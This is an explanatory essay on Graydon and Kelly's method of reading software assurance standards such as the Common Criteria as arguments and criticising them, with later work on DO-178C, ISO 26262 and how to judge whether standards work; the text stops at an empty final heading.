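# Graydon and Kelly on using argumentation to evaluate assurance standards

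## How can a standard be read as an argument and tested?

An assurance standard is meant to justify confidence that systems conforming to it are adequately safe or secure. Aviation has one for flight software, and carmakers and medical-device firms have their own. Passengers cannot inspect the software that flies their aircraft, so they trust that somebody checked it against the standard. Conformance means only that a system meets the standard's requirements, so whether it gives good reason to believe the system is safe depends on what those requirements are.

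Graydon and Kelly (2013) proposed testing a standard by writing out the argument its requirements imply, from evidence to conclusion, and then challenging that argument as a sceptical reviewer would. They tried this on the Common Criteria (2009), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and published the result in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (*Information and Software Technology*, volume 55, issue 9, pages 1551–1562).

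Patrick Graydon works on safety and security arguments and their use in certification. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, later examined ways to quantify the confidence such arguments deserve. Tim Kelly wrote his 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York on arguing safety systematically, and in 2004 he co-wrote a paper on the diagram notation that the 2013 method uses.

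### Arguments, safety cases and a factory robot

An assurance argument is a set of linked claims, supported by evidence, that leads to a conclusion such as "this system is adequately safe to operate". A safety case consists of a safety argument and the evidence it cites, for one system in one setting. Graydon and Kelly insist on both parts because the evidence supports the conclusion and readers need the argument to understand what the evidence is for.

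Most steps in these arguments are inductive, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. For example, a clean test report can mislead if the test cases missed a requirement or the testers ran the wrong version of the software.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents such arguments as diagrams. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold strategies, rounded boxes hold context and circles hold evidence. Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it.

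Graydon and Kelly illustrate GSN with a hypothetical robot that carries parts around a factory. The top rectangle holds the main claim, that the robot is adequately safe to operate. Rounded boxes beside it describe the robot and define its operating environment and "adequately safe". The strategy, shown below the claim, is to argue that the robot is safe with respect to each hazard in a hazard log. One hazard is collision with a human worker. The claim that the design manages this hazard is supported by a narrower claim, that the robot stops short of a worker in its path, which is supported by safety test results, shown in a circle. Another rounded box contains the assumption that workers will not move faster than 20 miles per hour.

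A full argument would probably support those tests with reviews, analysis and testing of the components. But the diagram is already useful, because someone who doubts the 20 mph limit, or wonders whether the tests included a worker stepping out from behind a rack, can point to the exact box they are questioning.

### Why ad hoc review is a poor fit

Committees write most software standards and then invite comments from interested parties. Graydon writes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that ad hoc review by committee members is also the usual way to assess software safety standards.

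This works well for many standards. Graydon and Kelly give the example of the World Wide Web Consortium's XML standard, which sets the syntax of a common format for exchanging documents. Its purpose is compatibility. It specifies properties that anyone can see in a document, such as the form of tags and escape sequences, and a document either has them or lacks them. The standard succeeds if it cleanly separates conforming documents from non-conforming ones and if enough people adopt it. Reviewers reading a draft are well placed to spot a vague clause or a rule that would discourage adoption.

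DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software, addresses safety indirectly, through properties of the software and of the process that produced it. Nobody can measure a program's contribution to an aircraft's safety as directly as one can check a tag for a missing bracket. Developers must break requirements down over the structure of the software and test against those requirements until the tests reach a specified coverage. For flight-critical software, the target is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome on its own.

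Meeting rules like these gives some support to a belief in safety. DO-178B is fit for purpose only if that support is strong enough, meaning that conforming software makes an acceptable contribution to hazards and their management. A reviewer could find every clause clear and sensible without asking whether all the evidence together is sufficient.

Graydon and Kelly also argue by analogy that structured reviews of standards should work better than ad hoc ones, because structured reviews of software do. This is reasonable, but they did not demonstrate it by comparing the two kinds of review side by side. They did show that their method found issues (121, by their count) in a standard that had already been through several rounds of ordinary review.

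Others had read standards as arguments before Graydon and Kelly. *Structured Assurance Cases* (Ankrum and Kromholz, 2005) modelled the arguments of three standards, including DO-178B and the Common Criteria. *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* (Galloway, Paige and colleagues, 2005) used an argument template to justify replacing tests with mathematical proof. But Graydon and Kelly knew of nobody before them who had captured a safety or security standard's argument to criticise it.

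### Argument capture

The analyst starts with the main claim that people want conformance to support. This claim comes from how they use the standard, and the text may never state it. If a regulator treats conformance as grounds for believing that a program's part in any hazard is acceptable, then that is the claim to test. A standard with several uses needs several evaluations, since evidence that is good enough for one conclusion may not be enough for another. For the Common Criteria, Graydon and Kelly used a diagram in the standard's security model to build the main claim that the product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets".

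The analyst next considers the requirements at the bottom. DO-178B, for instance, requires "reviews and analyses" of source code that cover uninitialised variables, among other things. The analyst turns this requirement into a claim that the program never uses a variable or constant before initialising it, with the review or analysis as evidence.

The analyst then works out what each group of requirements is for and records that purpose as an intermediate claim. Section headings and explanatory text usually show this purpose, but not always. DO-178B requires configuration management to ensure that changes are "recorded, approved, and implemented", but gives no reason, so the analyst has to make a reasoned guess. Graydon and Kelly count the missing explanation as a flaw in itself.

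The analyst must leave flaws in the standard's reasoning uncorrected, because a corrected argument would represent a better standard than the one published. This is probably the hard part, since an engineer who notices a gap will want to fill it. The analyst also keeps the standard's own wording as far as practical, especially where it is confusing. If the text lists several objectives for several requirements without matching them up, the captured argument leaves them unmatched, and if the reasoning skips a step, the argument skips it too.

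### Capturing the rules on development security

The ALC_DVS family of requirements in the Common Criteria covers security where the developer builds the product, including the physical protection of the site and the selection of staff. Graydon and Kelly used fixed rules to translate these requirements into an argument. A document that the developer must hand over became evidence. A property that the document must have became a claim supported by that document. Anything that the evaluator must confirm became a claim supported by a report.

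The family does not clearly state its objective, so Graydon and Kelly took one from an application note, which describes the family as dealing with measures "to remove or reduce threats existing at the developer's site". The top claim in the argument they captured is that those measures are adequate. The support for this claim depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL), one of seven predefined packages of requirements that run from 1 (least assurance) to 7 (most).

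| Supporting claim | Evidence | EALs |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation describes all the measures necessary to protect the product's design and implementation | The development security documentation | 3–7 |
| The developer is applying the measures | The evaluators' report on site visits | 3–7 |
| The measures provide the necessary level of protection | The rationale in the documentation | 6–7 |

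The family's argument looks odd at EALs 3 to 5, where the top claim is that the measures are adequate but the only support is that the developer has documented them and follows them. A poorly protected site with accurate documentation might seem to pass. A defender of the standard could answer that the documentation has to describe all the *necessary* measures, so an evaluator who accepts it has already accepted that they are enough. That may be right, but then nobody has to write down a justification until EAL 6. This point is not among the fifteen sample issues that Graydon and Kelly published, but it is easy to see once the claims are set beside their evidence.

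According to the full text of the Common Criteria, evaluators "should" visit the site but may skip the visit if the evaluation authority agrees, so a conforming evaluation can lack the site-visit report that appears in the captured argument. The requirements also cover only the measures in place at the time of evaluation and explicitly exclude whether the developer intends to maintain them afterwards.

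### Argument criticism

The analyst now goes through the captured argument in fragments, each holding a few related steps of reasoning, much as a reviewer would go through the safety argument for a real system. Graydon and Kelly give eight checks for each fragment:

1. Look for wording that is vague or that readers could misinterpret.
2. Draw out the assumptions that nobody wrote down.
3. Judge whether each assumption, written down or not, is necessary and reasonable.
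4. Search for well-known fallacies.
5. Find supposedly independent lines of reasoning that depend on the same sub-argument. (Two sets of tests are not two separate reasons if both rely on one faulty specification.)
6. Consider practices that one would expect to see but that are absent, and ask whether adding them could practicably strengthen the argument.
7. Ask whether bad experience with similar systems counts as evidence against the claims.
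8. Judge, subjectively, how strong the argument is.

A careful outsider could make a fair attempt at the checks on wording, assumptions and logic. Spotting absent practices and recalling bad experience are harder for an outsider because they depend on what the analyst already knows. Graydon and Kelly concede that someone unfamiliar with a practice may fail to call for it.

The search for absent practices also needs a stopping point, since somebody can always think of one more test. Here Graydon and Kelly adopt a rule first proposed by Brian Randell, "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP. The analyst first asks whether the evidence is manifestly sufficient, or grossly insufficient, for the risk at stake. In the broad grey area between those limits, every useful form of evidence is compulsory unless

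cost of the evidence ≫ remaining risk × expected gain in confidence,

where ≫ stands for "is grossly disproportionate to". The rule leans towards asking for more. Evidence that costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth still goes in, and only a gross mismatch excuses its absence. A cheap automated check on a high-risk product is an easy case for inclusion; months of mathematical proof for a low-risk one probably is not.

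A standard has to cover many systems, and evidence that is practical for one may be impractical for another. The analyst therefore raises an issue wherever supplying the evidence would be reasonable in at least a large proportion of cases. To handle the remaining cases, the standard can require developers either to supply the evidence or its equivalent, or to show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 already has such a mechanism.

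The formula looks more exact than it is, because there is no agreed unit of confidence. Graydon surveyed five existing ways of describing confidence, from integrity levels to probability networks, and concluded that none was ideal for every use. Hawkins and colleagues weigh the cost of closing a gap in the evidence against the risk that the gap poses, but leave the risk to expert judgement. Two competent analysts could apply ACARP to the same clause and disagree. Graydon and Kelly call it the only reasonable general-purpose rule, which is a strong claim, since they compare it with no alternatives and admit that not everyone recognises it. Still, it sensibly requires anyone who wants to leave out useful evidence to explain why.

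### Issue sentencing

Some of the issues will come from the analyst misreading the standard during capture. The analyst therefore checks each issue against the standard to determine what defect in the text, if any, caused it.

The analyst discards an issue only if it reflects no deficiency in the standard. Suppose the captured argument contains an undefined term. If the standard or a document it formally incorporates defines the term, the analyst missed the definition and discards the issue. Otherwise, the issue stands. If the analyst captured the argument incorrectly but the text is also deficient, the analyst clarifies the description of the issue and reports it.

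Sentencing mainly guards against misreading the standard. It protects less well against a poor engineering judgement, such as an optimistic guess at what a new kind of test would cost, because rereading the standard will not reveal the mistake.

### Criticising the rules on tools

The Common Criteria's requirements on development tools (ALC_TAT) illustrate the critical steps. A defective compiler or analysis tool can introduce a security flaw into a product or fail to detect one that is already there. The stated aim of these requirements is to keep "ill-defined, inconsistent or incorrect" tools out of development.

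The requirements beneath that aim are narrower. From EAL 4 upwards, each tool must be "well-defined", and its documentation must unambiguously define every statement, convention, directive and option that the developer uses. An application note describes well-defined tools as "clearly and completely described", and gives as examples programming languages and computer-aided design systems based on a published standard. A tool developed in-house needs further investigation, but only to clarify whether it is well-defined.

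Graydon and Kelly object that this evidence shows only that a tool's inputs and outputs are unambiguous, not that the tool produces the right output for a given input. A compiler can have a flawless manual and implement a language with an international standard, yet still translate correct source code into wrong machine code. Because the aim concerns incorrect tools and the evidence addresses only ill-defined ones, the argument holds only if one assumes that a well-described tool is correct, which is plainly unreasonable once written out.

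Rereading the standard also leaves the issue unresolved. Its definition of "well-defined" does not include correctness. Higher levels of the family add requirements about the coding standards that developers follow, which have no bearing on whether the compiler works. Elsewhere, the Common Criteria requires development tools to be under configuration management, but that only controls changes to a tool, so a compiler that was wrong from the start would remain wrong.

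Tests of the finished product would expose some compiler faults, and an analyst should take that into account when judging how much the gap matters. But tests miss some faults, and they offer little protection against an analysis tool that wrongly reports that a program is clean.

Graydon and Kelly propose repairing the standard by requiring evidence that each tool is fit for the developer's purpose. The strength of that evidence should match the risk that a failure of the tool would pose. A compiler for a smart card's cryptographic code would then need much stronger evidence than the program that formats the user manual. They do not specify what the evidence should consist of, and they present their repairs as possible improvements, not as the best ones available.

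### An argument about procedures

Neither example mentions a particular product. A security argument for a real firewall or smart card would describe its design and ideally trace each threat through the security objectives and functional requirements to the evidence, so that the greatest threats could get the most attention. An argument captured from a standard has no threats to trace, because the standard applies to products that do not exist yet.

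The captured argument is therefore about procedures. On testing, for example, Graydon and Kelly captured the claims that the developer carried out the planned tests, recorded the results correctly and covered the specified interfaces. The argument omits the test results, which would be central to a case for any one product. That makes it useless as a safety or security case, but it is the right form for judging a standard, since every conforming product will have these procedures in common.

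A hole in the captured argument does not show that any given product is insecure, because a developer may check its compiler thoroughly even though the standard does not require it. An argument without holes would show that the required procedures, if followed faithfully, give good reason to believe the conclusion. It would not show that a particular product is secure. Whether conforming products turn out safer in practice is a separate, empirical question.

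## What did the method find in the Common Criteria?

A Common Criteria evaluation involves a product, such as a firewall or a smart card, and a document called its security target. The security target describes the product and the security problem it addresses, then sets objectives for the product and for the environment where customers will use it. It also lists two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements state what the product must do, such as reject connections from a blocked address, and assurance requirements state what documents, tests and analyses should give people confidence that it does.

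Evaluators check that the security target is sound and consistent, then check the product against it. A successful evaluation therefore shows that the product meets its own security target, whatever that target requires.

Authors of security targets can pick assurance requirements one at a time from the standard's catalogue. The seven EALs are ready-made selections that make products easier to compare. The Common Criteria (2022) gives them these names and uses:

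| EAL | Name | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Some confidence in correct operation, where threats are not serious |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Low to moderate assurance, for example in older systems with incomplete development records |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Moderate assurance without substantial re-engineering |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Moderate to high assurance in ordinary commercial products |
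| 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | High assurance in products planned for it from the start |
| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High-risk situations and valuable assets |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Extremely high-risk situations, for products with narrow functions that suit mathematical analysis |

A higher EAL calls for more evidence. It does not add security functions, because those come from the functional requirements.

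### The case study

Graydon and Kelly chose the Common Criteria because it interests people in many countries and approaches security indirectly, as most assurance standards do. They studied version 3.1, revision 3. Graydon did the work alone over several weeks but did not record the time precisely.

Graydon and Kelly left out the requirements for protection profiles, which are optional templates for the security targets of one type of product and provide no direct evidence of security. They also left out the requirements for products assembled from separately evaluated components, and families of requirements that aren't in any evaluation assurance level (EAL), such as the one on fixing flaws after release.

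Graydon and Kelly's most debatable exclusion was the *Common Methodology*, a companion document that sets out the minimum actions an evaluator must perform. They argue that a standard should be clear enough to need as little outside clarification as possible. But evaluators work with both documents, so the methodology could fill some gaps in the standard. Graydon and Kelly consult the methodology when discussing some of their examples, and in two of the cases below, the methodology supports the weaker reading of the standard.

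The main worry about feasibility was that the analyst might have to guess so often when capturing the argument that most of the issues would reflect bad guesses. Graydon and Kelly therefore decided to call the performance excellent if fewer than 10% of the issues came from faulty capture, and to call capture infeasible if more than 90% did.

Graydon raised 173 issues and discarded 52 of them (30%) when he checked them against the standard. That left 121:

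| Type of issue | Number | Described in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate evidence | 60 | 10 |
| Misleading or inadequate explanation | 28 | 3 |
| Other, mostly vagueness | 33 | 2 |

An issue of missing evidence could be either a premise missing from the argument or a place where further evidence could practicably raise confidence. Unfortunately, the paper does not give separate counts for these two kinds among the 60. The difference matters because a missing premise is a fault in logic, while whether further evidence is practicable depends on a judgement about cost. Issues of explanation arose where the stated purpose of some evidence was broader than the evidence could support or narrower than the overall argument needed.

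### What the tests have to cover

At EAL 2 and above, developers must show how their tests correspond to the functional specification, which describes the interfaces to the product's security functions. The evaluator determines that this specification is an accurate and complete version of the functional requirements. Together, these steps are meant to show that the product meets its functional requirements.

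This chain has a weak point, because nobody has to test the complete product directly against the original requirements. Suppose a firewall must log every rejected connection, but its specification mentions only those from outside the network. A firewall that logs only those will pass tests written from the specification, and it may pass the evaluation too if the evaluator overlooks the discrepancy. Graydon and Kelly would require tests of individual units, units working together and the whole system, since each kind catches faults that the others miss.

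The standard also requires tests of the product's internals, covering every subsystem in the design from EAL 3 and every module from EAL 5. The aim is to show that correct outward behaviour "stems from correctly operating internal functionality". But a test can exercise a module without running most of its code. For example, logging in with a valid password doesn't run the login module's code for handling an overlong password, which an attacker might target first.

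One of Graydon and Kelly's more persuasive proposals is to measure how much of the code the tests run and set a minimum for each EAL. DO-178B, the airborne software standard, already requires tests of less critical software to execute every statement, and tools for measuring this are easy to get. They think developers could manage it even at EAL 3.

The wording of the testing requirements also causes problems. At EALs 3 to 5, the developer's analysis must demonstrate that all the security interfaces "have been tested", but the standard does not define "tested". One test per interface might be enough, or the developer might also need to try invalid and extreme inputs. The *Common Methodology* of the time was lenient, requiring only that each interface appear in the coverage analysis and match up with tests. Under that reading, the claim that an interface has been tested gives little idea of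 how well it works.

At EALs 6 and 7, one objective is to confirm that the developer performed "exhaustive" tests of all the interfaces. The requirement, however, is only for "complete" testing. According to an application note, this means exercising every parameter, including values at its limits and values that the product should reject. The note describes such testing as "not, strictly speaking, exhaustive", because the developer need not try every possible value.

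Nobody could test every combination of inputs to an interface. With just two 32-bit parameters, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million per second. The requirement is sensible, but the objective is impossible to meet, so a reader who sees only the objective will believe that the tests showed far more than they did. Graydon and Kelly suggest moving the clearer language of the application note into the requirement.

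### Whether the evidence is about the delivered product

Even a careful review of a product's source code is worthless if the developer built the delivered product from different code. Several requirements in the 2009 standard are relevant to this problem. From EAL 3, the developer must describe how the configuration management system, which controls versions of files, is used in development. From EAL 4, the source must be detailed enough to generate the product without further design decisions, and the configuration management system must support automated production.

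Together, the requirements show only that the developer *could* have built this product from this source. They don't establish the claim that the developer did, though each looks reasonable when read alone. A developer with a good automated system might still ship a version that an engineer patched by hand.

At EALs 6 and 7, the evaluator must also determine that following the production procedures results in the product supplied for testing. Graydon and Kelly object that the evaluator might overlook subtle differences. This objection is much weaker than their case at the lower levels, since an evaluator might overlook something in almost any check. For the lower levels, they suggest automating the build and keeping its logs, or having developers initial each manual step on a checklist.

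Formal proofs raise a similar question at EAL 7. The developer must prove that the product's design is a correct and complete refinement of its formal functional specification, meaning that the more detailed design satisfies everything the specification requires. But people make mistakes in proofs and in translating designs into mathematical notation, and proof-checking software can have defects. An appendix to the standard suggests using tools when proofs by hand would be "long winded and incomprehensible", but neither requires nor advises assessing whether those tools are fit for use.

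Most families of requirements oblige the evaluator to confirm that the developer's documents have the required content, so the evaluator has to look at the proof. But reading a long proof is an unreliable way to find an error in it. Graydon and Kelly would require an automated proof checker and evidence that any tools used are fit for purpose.

### Whether the evidence is enough

Whoever writes a security target must explain why they chose its assurance requirements. Under the *Common Methodology*, "any explanation" counted as correct if it had no obvious inconsistencies with the rest of the security target. A security target for a bank's firewall could specify EAL 2 for a coherent but unconvincing reason and still satisfy the requirement. DO-178B leaves less room for this because it prescribes the assurance requirements according to the consequences of a failure.

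The Common Criteria has a good defence here, because a product may end up in many different places and only its buyers know what they stand to lose. Graydon and Kelly accept that leaving the judgement to buyers could be reasonable. They object that the standard requires authors to include a rationale in a document that evaluators then assess, which creates the false impression that somebody has judged the requirements suitable for the product's likely uses. They would make evaluators ask whether adding another requirement from the catalogue would practicably increase confidence.

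The standard is also vague about the search for vulnerabilities. At EALs 2 and 3, the evaluator must independently analyse the product's documents to identify potential weaknesses. Higher levels call for a "focused" analysis and then a "methodical" one. The standard defines neither word, so readers can't tell how much more the evaluator has to do or how much more confidence the result deserves. It also grades the strength of the attackers the product must resist from "Basic" to "High" without defining the grades.

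Graydon and Kelly place "focused" analysis at EAL 5 and "methodical" analysis at EALs 6 and 7. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria places them at EALs 4 and 5, with "advanced methodical" analysis at higher levels. This may be a mistake in the paper, since its levels for the attackers' strength match the 2022 edition, but the difference doesn't affect the complaint about undefined words.

The criticism was not entirely new. Sean Barnum had called in 2010 for vulnerabilities to be assessed more objectively and consistently, and Graydon and Kelly do not claim that every issue they raise is new. They offer no criteria for a "focused" analysis because they lacked the expertise. Instead, they suggest that the standard define the attackers' grades and perhaps require analysts to have experience with similar systems.

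### How much weight the 121 issues can bear

The limits for feasibility were generous, since Graydon could have discarded eight of every nine issues without the method being labelled "infeasible". He discarded only 30%, and Graydon and Kelly fairly describe the noise as significant but not overwhelming. But Graydon captured the argument, criticised it and checked the issues himself. If he misread a clause the same way twice, the resulting issue is among the 121 he kept.

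No second analyst repeated the work, so we can't tell how many of the 121 issues another person would find or how many they would add. Graydon and Kelly acknowledge that analysts can report spurious issues, miss real ones and misjudge costs. A repeat by someone who had not seen Graydon's list would have been a useful test, and the several weeks of work required would not have been prohibitive.

Graydon and Kelly also had no objective measure of whether an issue was interesting, so they published fifteen that they considered among the most serious and let readers decide. The eight above seem to merit attention, but they were selected from the best, so readers cannot use them to judge the 106 unpublished issues. The total of 121 is best read as the number of issues that one careful analyst thought worth reporting.

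Graydon had a general background in high-integrity systems but no particular expertise in software security, so he could not search systematically for bad experience with similar products that might count against the standard's claims. Graydon and Kelly argue that his inexperience should have made him less likely to find interesting issues, so an expert would presumably find more. This is only partly convincing, because an expert might also have dismissed some of his issues, knowing for example that a particular kind of evidence costs more than it appears to or that another check already covers the risk.

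Graydon and Kelly treated any interesting issue in such a well-reviewed standard as enough to show that their method could reveal defects. They did not compare the method with ordinary review, so their results don't rule out that a careful reader with several weeks would have found many of the same problems without diagrams. Anyone who reads the objective and its application note together can see the contradiction over "exhaustive" testing. Capturing the argument probably helped more with the link between source and product, where the analyst had to assemble requirements from different families before the gap became obvious.

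Graydon and Kelly accept that experienced evaluators may know what a good evaluation needs and do more than the standard demands. Their findings concern how much confidence an evaluation justifies when it follows the standard as written. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't easily tell whether the evaluator did more.

### What later editions changed

The clearest change since 2009 concerns the link between source files and the finished product. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) includes checks for ALC_TDA, a family of requirements on development artefacts. Its first level requires the developer to record a list of unique identifiers for the source files when building the product. The developer must add a timestamp and the list's origin, protect the list from unauthorised changes, and provide a way to trace the finished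 product back to it. The evaluator follows that trace and checks that the result matches the list.

This resembles the build logs that Graydon and Kelly proposed, but that does not show that they influenced it. The second level checks the list against the source files under configuration management, and the third concerns regenerating the product with well-defined tools. Rebuilding the product should give stronger evidence than a log, but a defective compiler could reproduce the same defect each time.

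However, none of the seven EALs in the 2022 edition includes ALC_TDA. According to the Common Criteria, authors often add it to an EAL, but a product can reach even EAL 7 without it. ALC_TDA therefore remedies the original issue only for products whose security targets include it.

Graydon and Kelly's criticism about code coverage may be too harsh for EAL 7, the top level. EAL 7 includes testing against the "implementation representation", which for software means the source code, and they do not mention this component when they discuss coverage. From EAL 3 to EAL 6, the 2022 packages still describe developers' tests in terms of the functional specification and the design. No package description mentions developers testing the complete system directly against the functional requirements, so the gap in system-level testing appears to remain.

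The 2022 edition requires anyone who adds a component to an EAL to justify its usefulness, but this does not help a buyer who wonders why the chosen EAL is so low. A duty only to explain the chosen assurance requirements is a weak test, because the *Common Methodology* defines "explain" as giving a reason for a course of action without arguing that it was the best one.

The same list defines "exhaustive" as following a plan sufficient to exercise "all possible avenues", which makes the word an even worse fit for tests that sample a few values. "Tested", "focused" and "methodical" are not among the list's 24 terms, although the methodology also adopts definitions from other parts of the standard. The list's strict definition of "prove" requires completely rigorous formal analysis, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether a particular proof contains a mistake.

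Corrections to the Common Criteria have continued. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long. Several early entries fix wrong cross-references, and one replaces "functional" with "assurance" in a table describing who should use which part. Other entries clarify what conforming to a package of requirements means. These corrections show that ordinary review does catch errors, including some technical ones.

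The board also confirms that the 2022 Common Criteria and the corresponding ISO/IEC standard have the same technical wording, so the next ISO/IEC edition helps show what has changed since. In May 2026, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) replaced the part that contains the assurance requirements. Its foreword lists two main changes: a review of the terminology and the addition of a missing developer action on formal models. The new edition still has components named "focused" and "methodical" vulnerability analysis.

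The Common Criteria's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) gave developers and certification bodies time to move from version 3.1, the line that Graydon and Kelly studied. In March 2026, CCUF (2026), a forum for users of the standard, reported that its technical communities had begun converting their protection profiles and security targets and had met "significant challenges".

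## Does a sound argument on paper show that a standard works?

Graydon and Kelly tried their whole method only on the Common Criteria. To see whether it would suit other standards, they briefly examined the structure of DO-178B and of IEC 61508 Part 3, a software safety standard used in several industries. Both describe the required evidence in detail. IEC 61508 also explains what the evidence is for, which should make its argument easier to capture. DO-178B explains less than the Common Criteria does, so an analyst would have to guess more often. Graydon and Kelly thought this problem could be overcome, because Galloway and colleagues had already extracted an argument from DO-178B. They did not look for faults in either standard.

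### The arguments in DO-178C and ISO 26262

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, gives little reason why its objectives should lead to safe software. In 2012, Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, began writing out the standard's argument, with funding from NASA and the US aviation regulator. Holloway points out in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that people who don't know why a standard succeeded in the past will struggle to predict whether it will keep succeeding.

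Holloway and Graydon (2018) published the finished argument in *Explicate ’78*. They aimed to explain the standard, and they wrote out the full argument before evaluating any of it. They also kept speculation to a minimum. Where Graydon and Kelly would have made a reasoned guess about why some evidence was enough, Holloway and Graydon wrote only that it was sufficient.

They had to do this often. DO-178C sets objectives for four levels of software, from A (most critical) to D. At Level D, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system, can be traced back to them, and are accurate and consistent. Level C adds further checks, such as whether the requirements are verifiable. Neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why Level D does not need these checks. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C mostly agreed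 that the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about the reasons, especially the reasons for assigning objectives to particular levels.

Holloway and Graydon evaluated the argument once it was complete and found that it draws a conclusion about safety from premises about correctness. This is reasonable only if a separate safety process has supplied the right requirements and chosen the right level, because software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement would still meet the objectives. They also found that the argument depends on complete documents, although no objective specifically requires showing that the software requirements are complete.

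They judged the main arguments generally adequate but found the supporting ones hard to assess without the details of a real project. The 2013 method has the same problem, since the analyst must judge the strength of each fragment with no project to look at.

In *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (2013), Birch, Rivett and colleagues wrote out the argument in the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems. They wanted to explain it and help engineers write better safety cases. The argument starts with hazardous events and the safety goal for each, then moves through requirements for the vehicle's systems to those for individual hardware and software components.

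This chain is the same for every conforming system, so Birch and colleagues think that engineers should concentrate on justifying its links for their own product. One of their examples is an electric car that might accelerate unexpectedly while manoeuvring among pedestrians. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. Birch and colleagues justify this limit by saying that, below it, the driver can still stop before hitting anyone. They say that companies do not typically write down such justifications.

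Argument capture therefore seems to work for other standards. There is less evidence about finding faults systematically, since neither project tried to. Inge (2023), in *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, came closer by applying software engineering techniques to the review of a British defence standard, and reported that the techniques could help.

### Four meanings of "work"

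In 2014 Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they describe relying on an unproven standard as an experiment, because developers build the software and learn only later whether it is safe. If nobody plans what data to collect, the experiment is unlikely to show much about whether the standard works.

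The participants did not agree on what "work" means. Graydon and Holloway sort their suggestions into four groups:

- A standard works if it limits the uncertainty in a claim about the software's behaviour or safety. Each requirement acts as a filter for faults, and together the filters let a certifier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- A standard works if it makes developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them. This may not help with new technology. A rule against most backward jumps might have prevented errors in assembly language, but it does not apply to most modern languages.
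- A standard works if it promotes competence, either by teaching good practice or by keeping out organisations that lack the necessary skills.
- A standard works if it gives certifiers the power to block unsafe systems or insist on better ones.

The 2013 method mainly tests a standard in the first sense, which Graydon and Holloway consider the most relevant to decisions about using software. But a standard can fail that test and still work in the fourth sense. A capable certifier could use a vague clause to demand a safer design, and the vagueness might help, but people would then be relying on the certifier's judgement.

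### The text, the practice and the recipe

Graydon and Holloway also distinguish three things a researcher might assess. The standard as written is its text. The standard as applied is what developers and assessors do with it. A recipe is a combination of practices that developers use to conform to it, such as requirements reviews, a programming language designed for high-integrity software, and tests that reach a specified coverage.

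They classify the 2013 method as one that studies a standard's text and assesses the standard by its parts. Studying the text is practical because a single researcher can do it and anyone who can afford the standard can read it, whereas companies often keep their defect records private. The text is also the same for every company, while practice varies.

An argument captured from a standard's text may not match what engineers do in practice. Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, drew on years of assessing companies and found that engineers sometimes write the required documents late, "to show to inspectors", instead of using them during development. The argument might cite a design document as a guide for the programmers even though they wrote it after the program.

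Wiels (2014) notes in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* that people have found bugs in certified aviation software. It is difficult to tell whether the objectives were inadequate or the developers did not meet them thoroughly enough. Reading a standard's text can reveal a missing objective, but not careless work on an existing one.

People may also dispute the captured argument. The committee behind DO-178C published reasons for some objectives but no overall argument, so analysts have no official version to compare with their own.

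A more serious drawback is that researchers often don't know how well each technique works. For example, engineers disagree about the value of modified condition/decision coverage, and little public data exists to settle the matter. Researchers could measure the effect of individual techniques with experiments, but they have done few.

Even good data on each technique might not show how well the techniques work together. Suppose a code review and a set of tests each catch 90% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 1% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% do. A captured argument could look the same in both cases.

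### McDermid's test of assurance levels

John McDermid, a computer scientist at York, proposed a different use of arguments at the workshop. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), he considers it infeasible to link standards directly to accidents, because safety also depends on engineers, managers and tools. He suggests asking how much uncertainty a standard removes about whether the requirements are right and whether the software meets them.

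McDermid's example starts with the claim that testing has shown that the software meets all its safety requirements, because the tests cover all the path conditions in the program. He then notes that the program might still have more complex data dependencies or fail with a run-time error. Reviews against coding standards and automated analysis of the code can both reduce the doubt about run-time errors. But reviews raise a new doubt about the reviewers' competence, and automated analysis raises one about the tool.

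An analyst could repeat this exercise for each assurance level and ask whether higher levels leave less uncertainty than lower ones. McDermid suggests starting with expert review, then trying experiments, perhaps with students, and finally using company data. He suspects that EN 50128, a railway software standard, would fail.

McDermid uses uncertainty as a measure for comparing levels or standards, and he contrasts this with Graydon and Kelly's recovery of the "hidden" argument in a standard. His question is easier to test because it needs only a ranking. However, a standard could pass even if every level were too weak, since the top level only has to be better than the ones below it.

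*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites an analysis of software for the C-130J transport aircraft that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. This is weak evidence that the levels make no difference, because many anomalies may be harmless and the two levels are similar. In DO-178C, Level A has 71 objectives and Level B has 69. Level D has only 26, so comparing A with D would be more informative. Daniels proposed an experiment that would allow this comparison, in which teams verify the same open-source program to different levels and record their effort and the defects they find.

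### The argument from a good safety record

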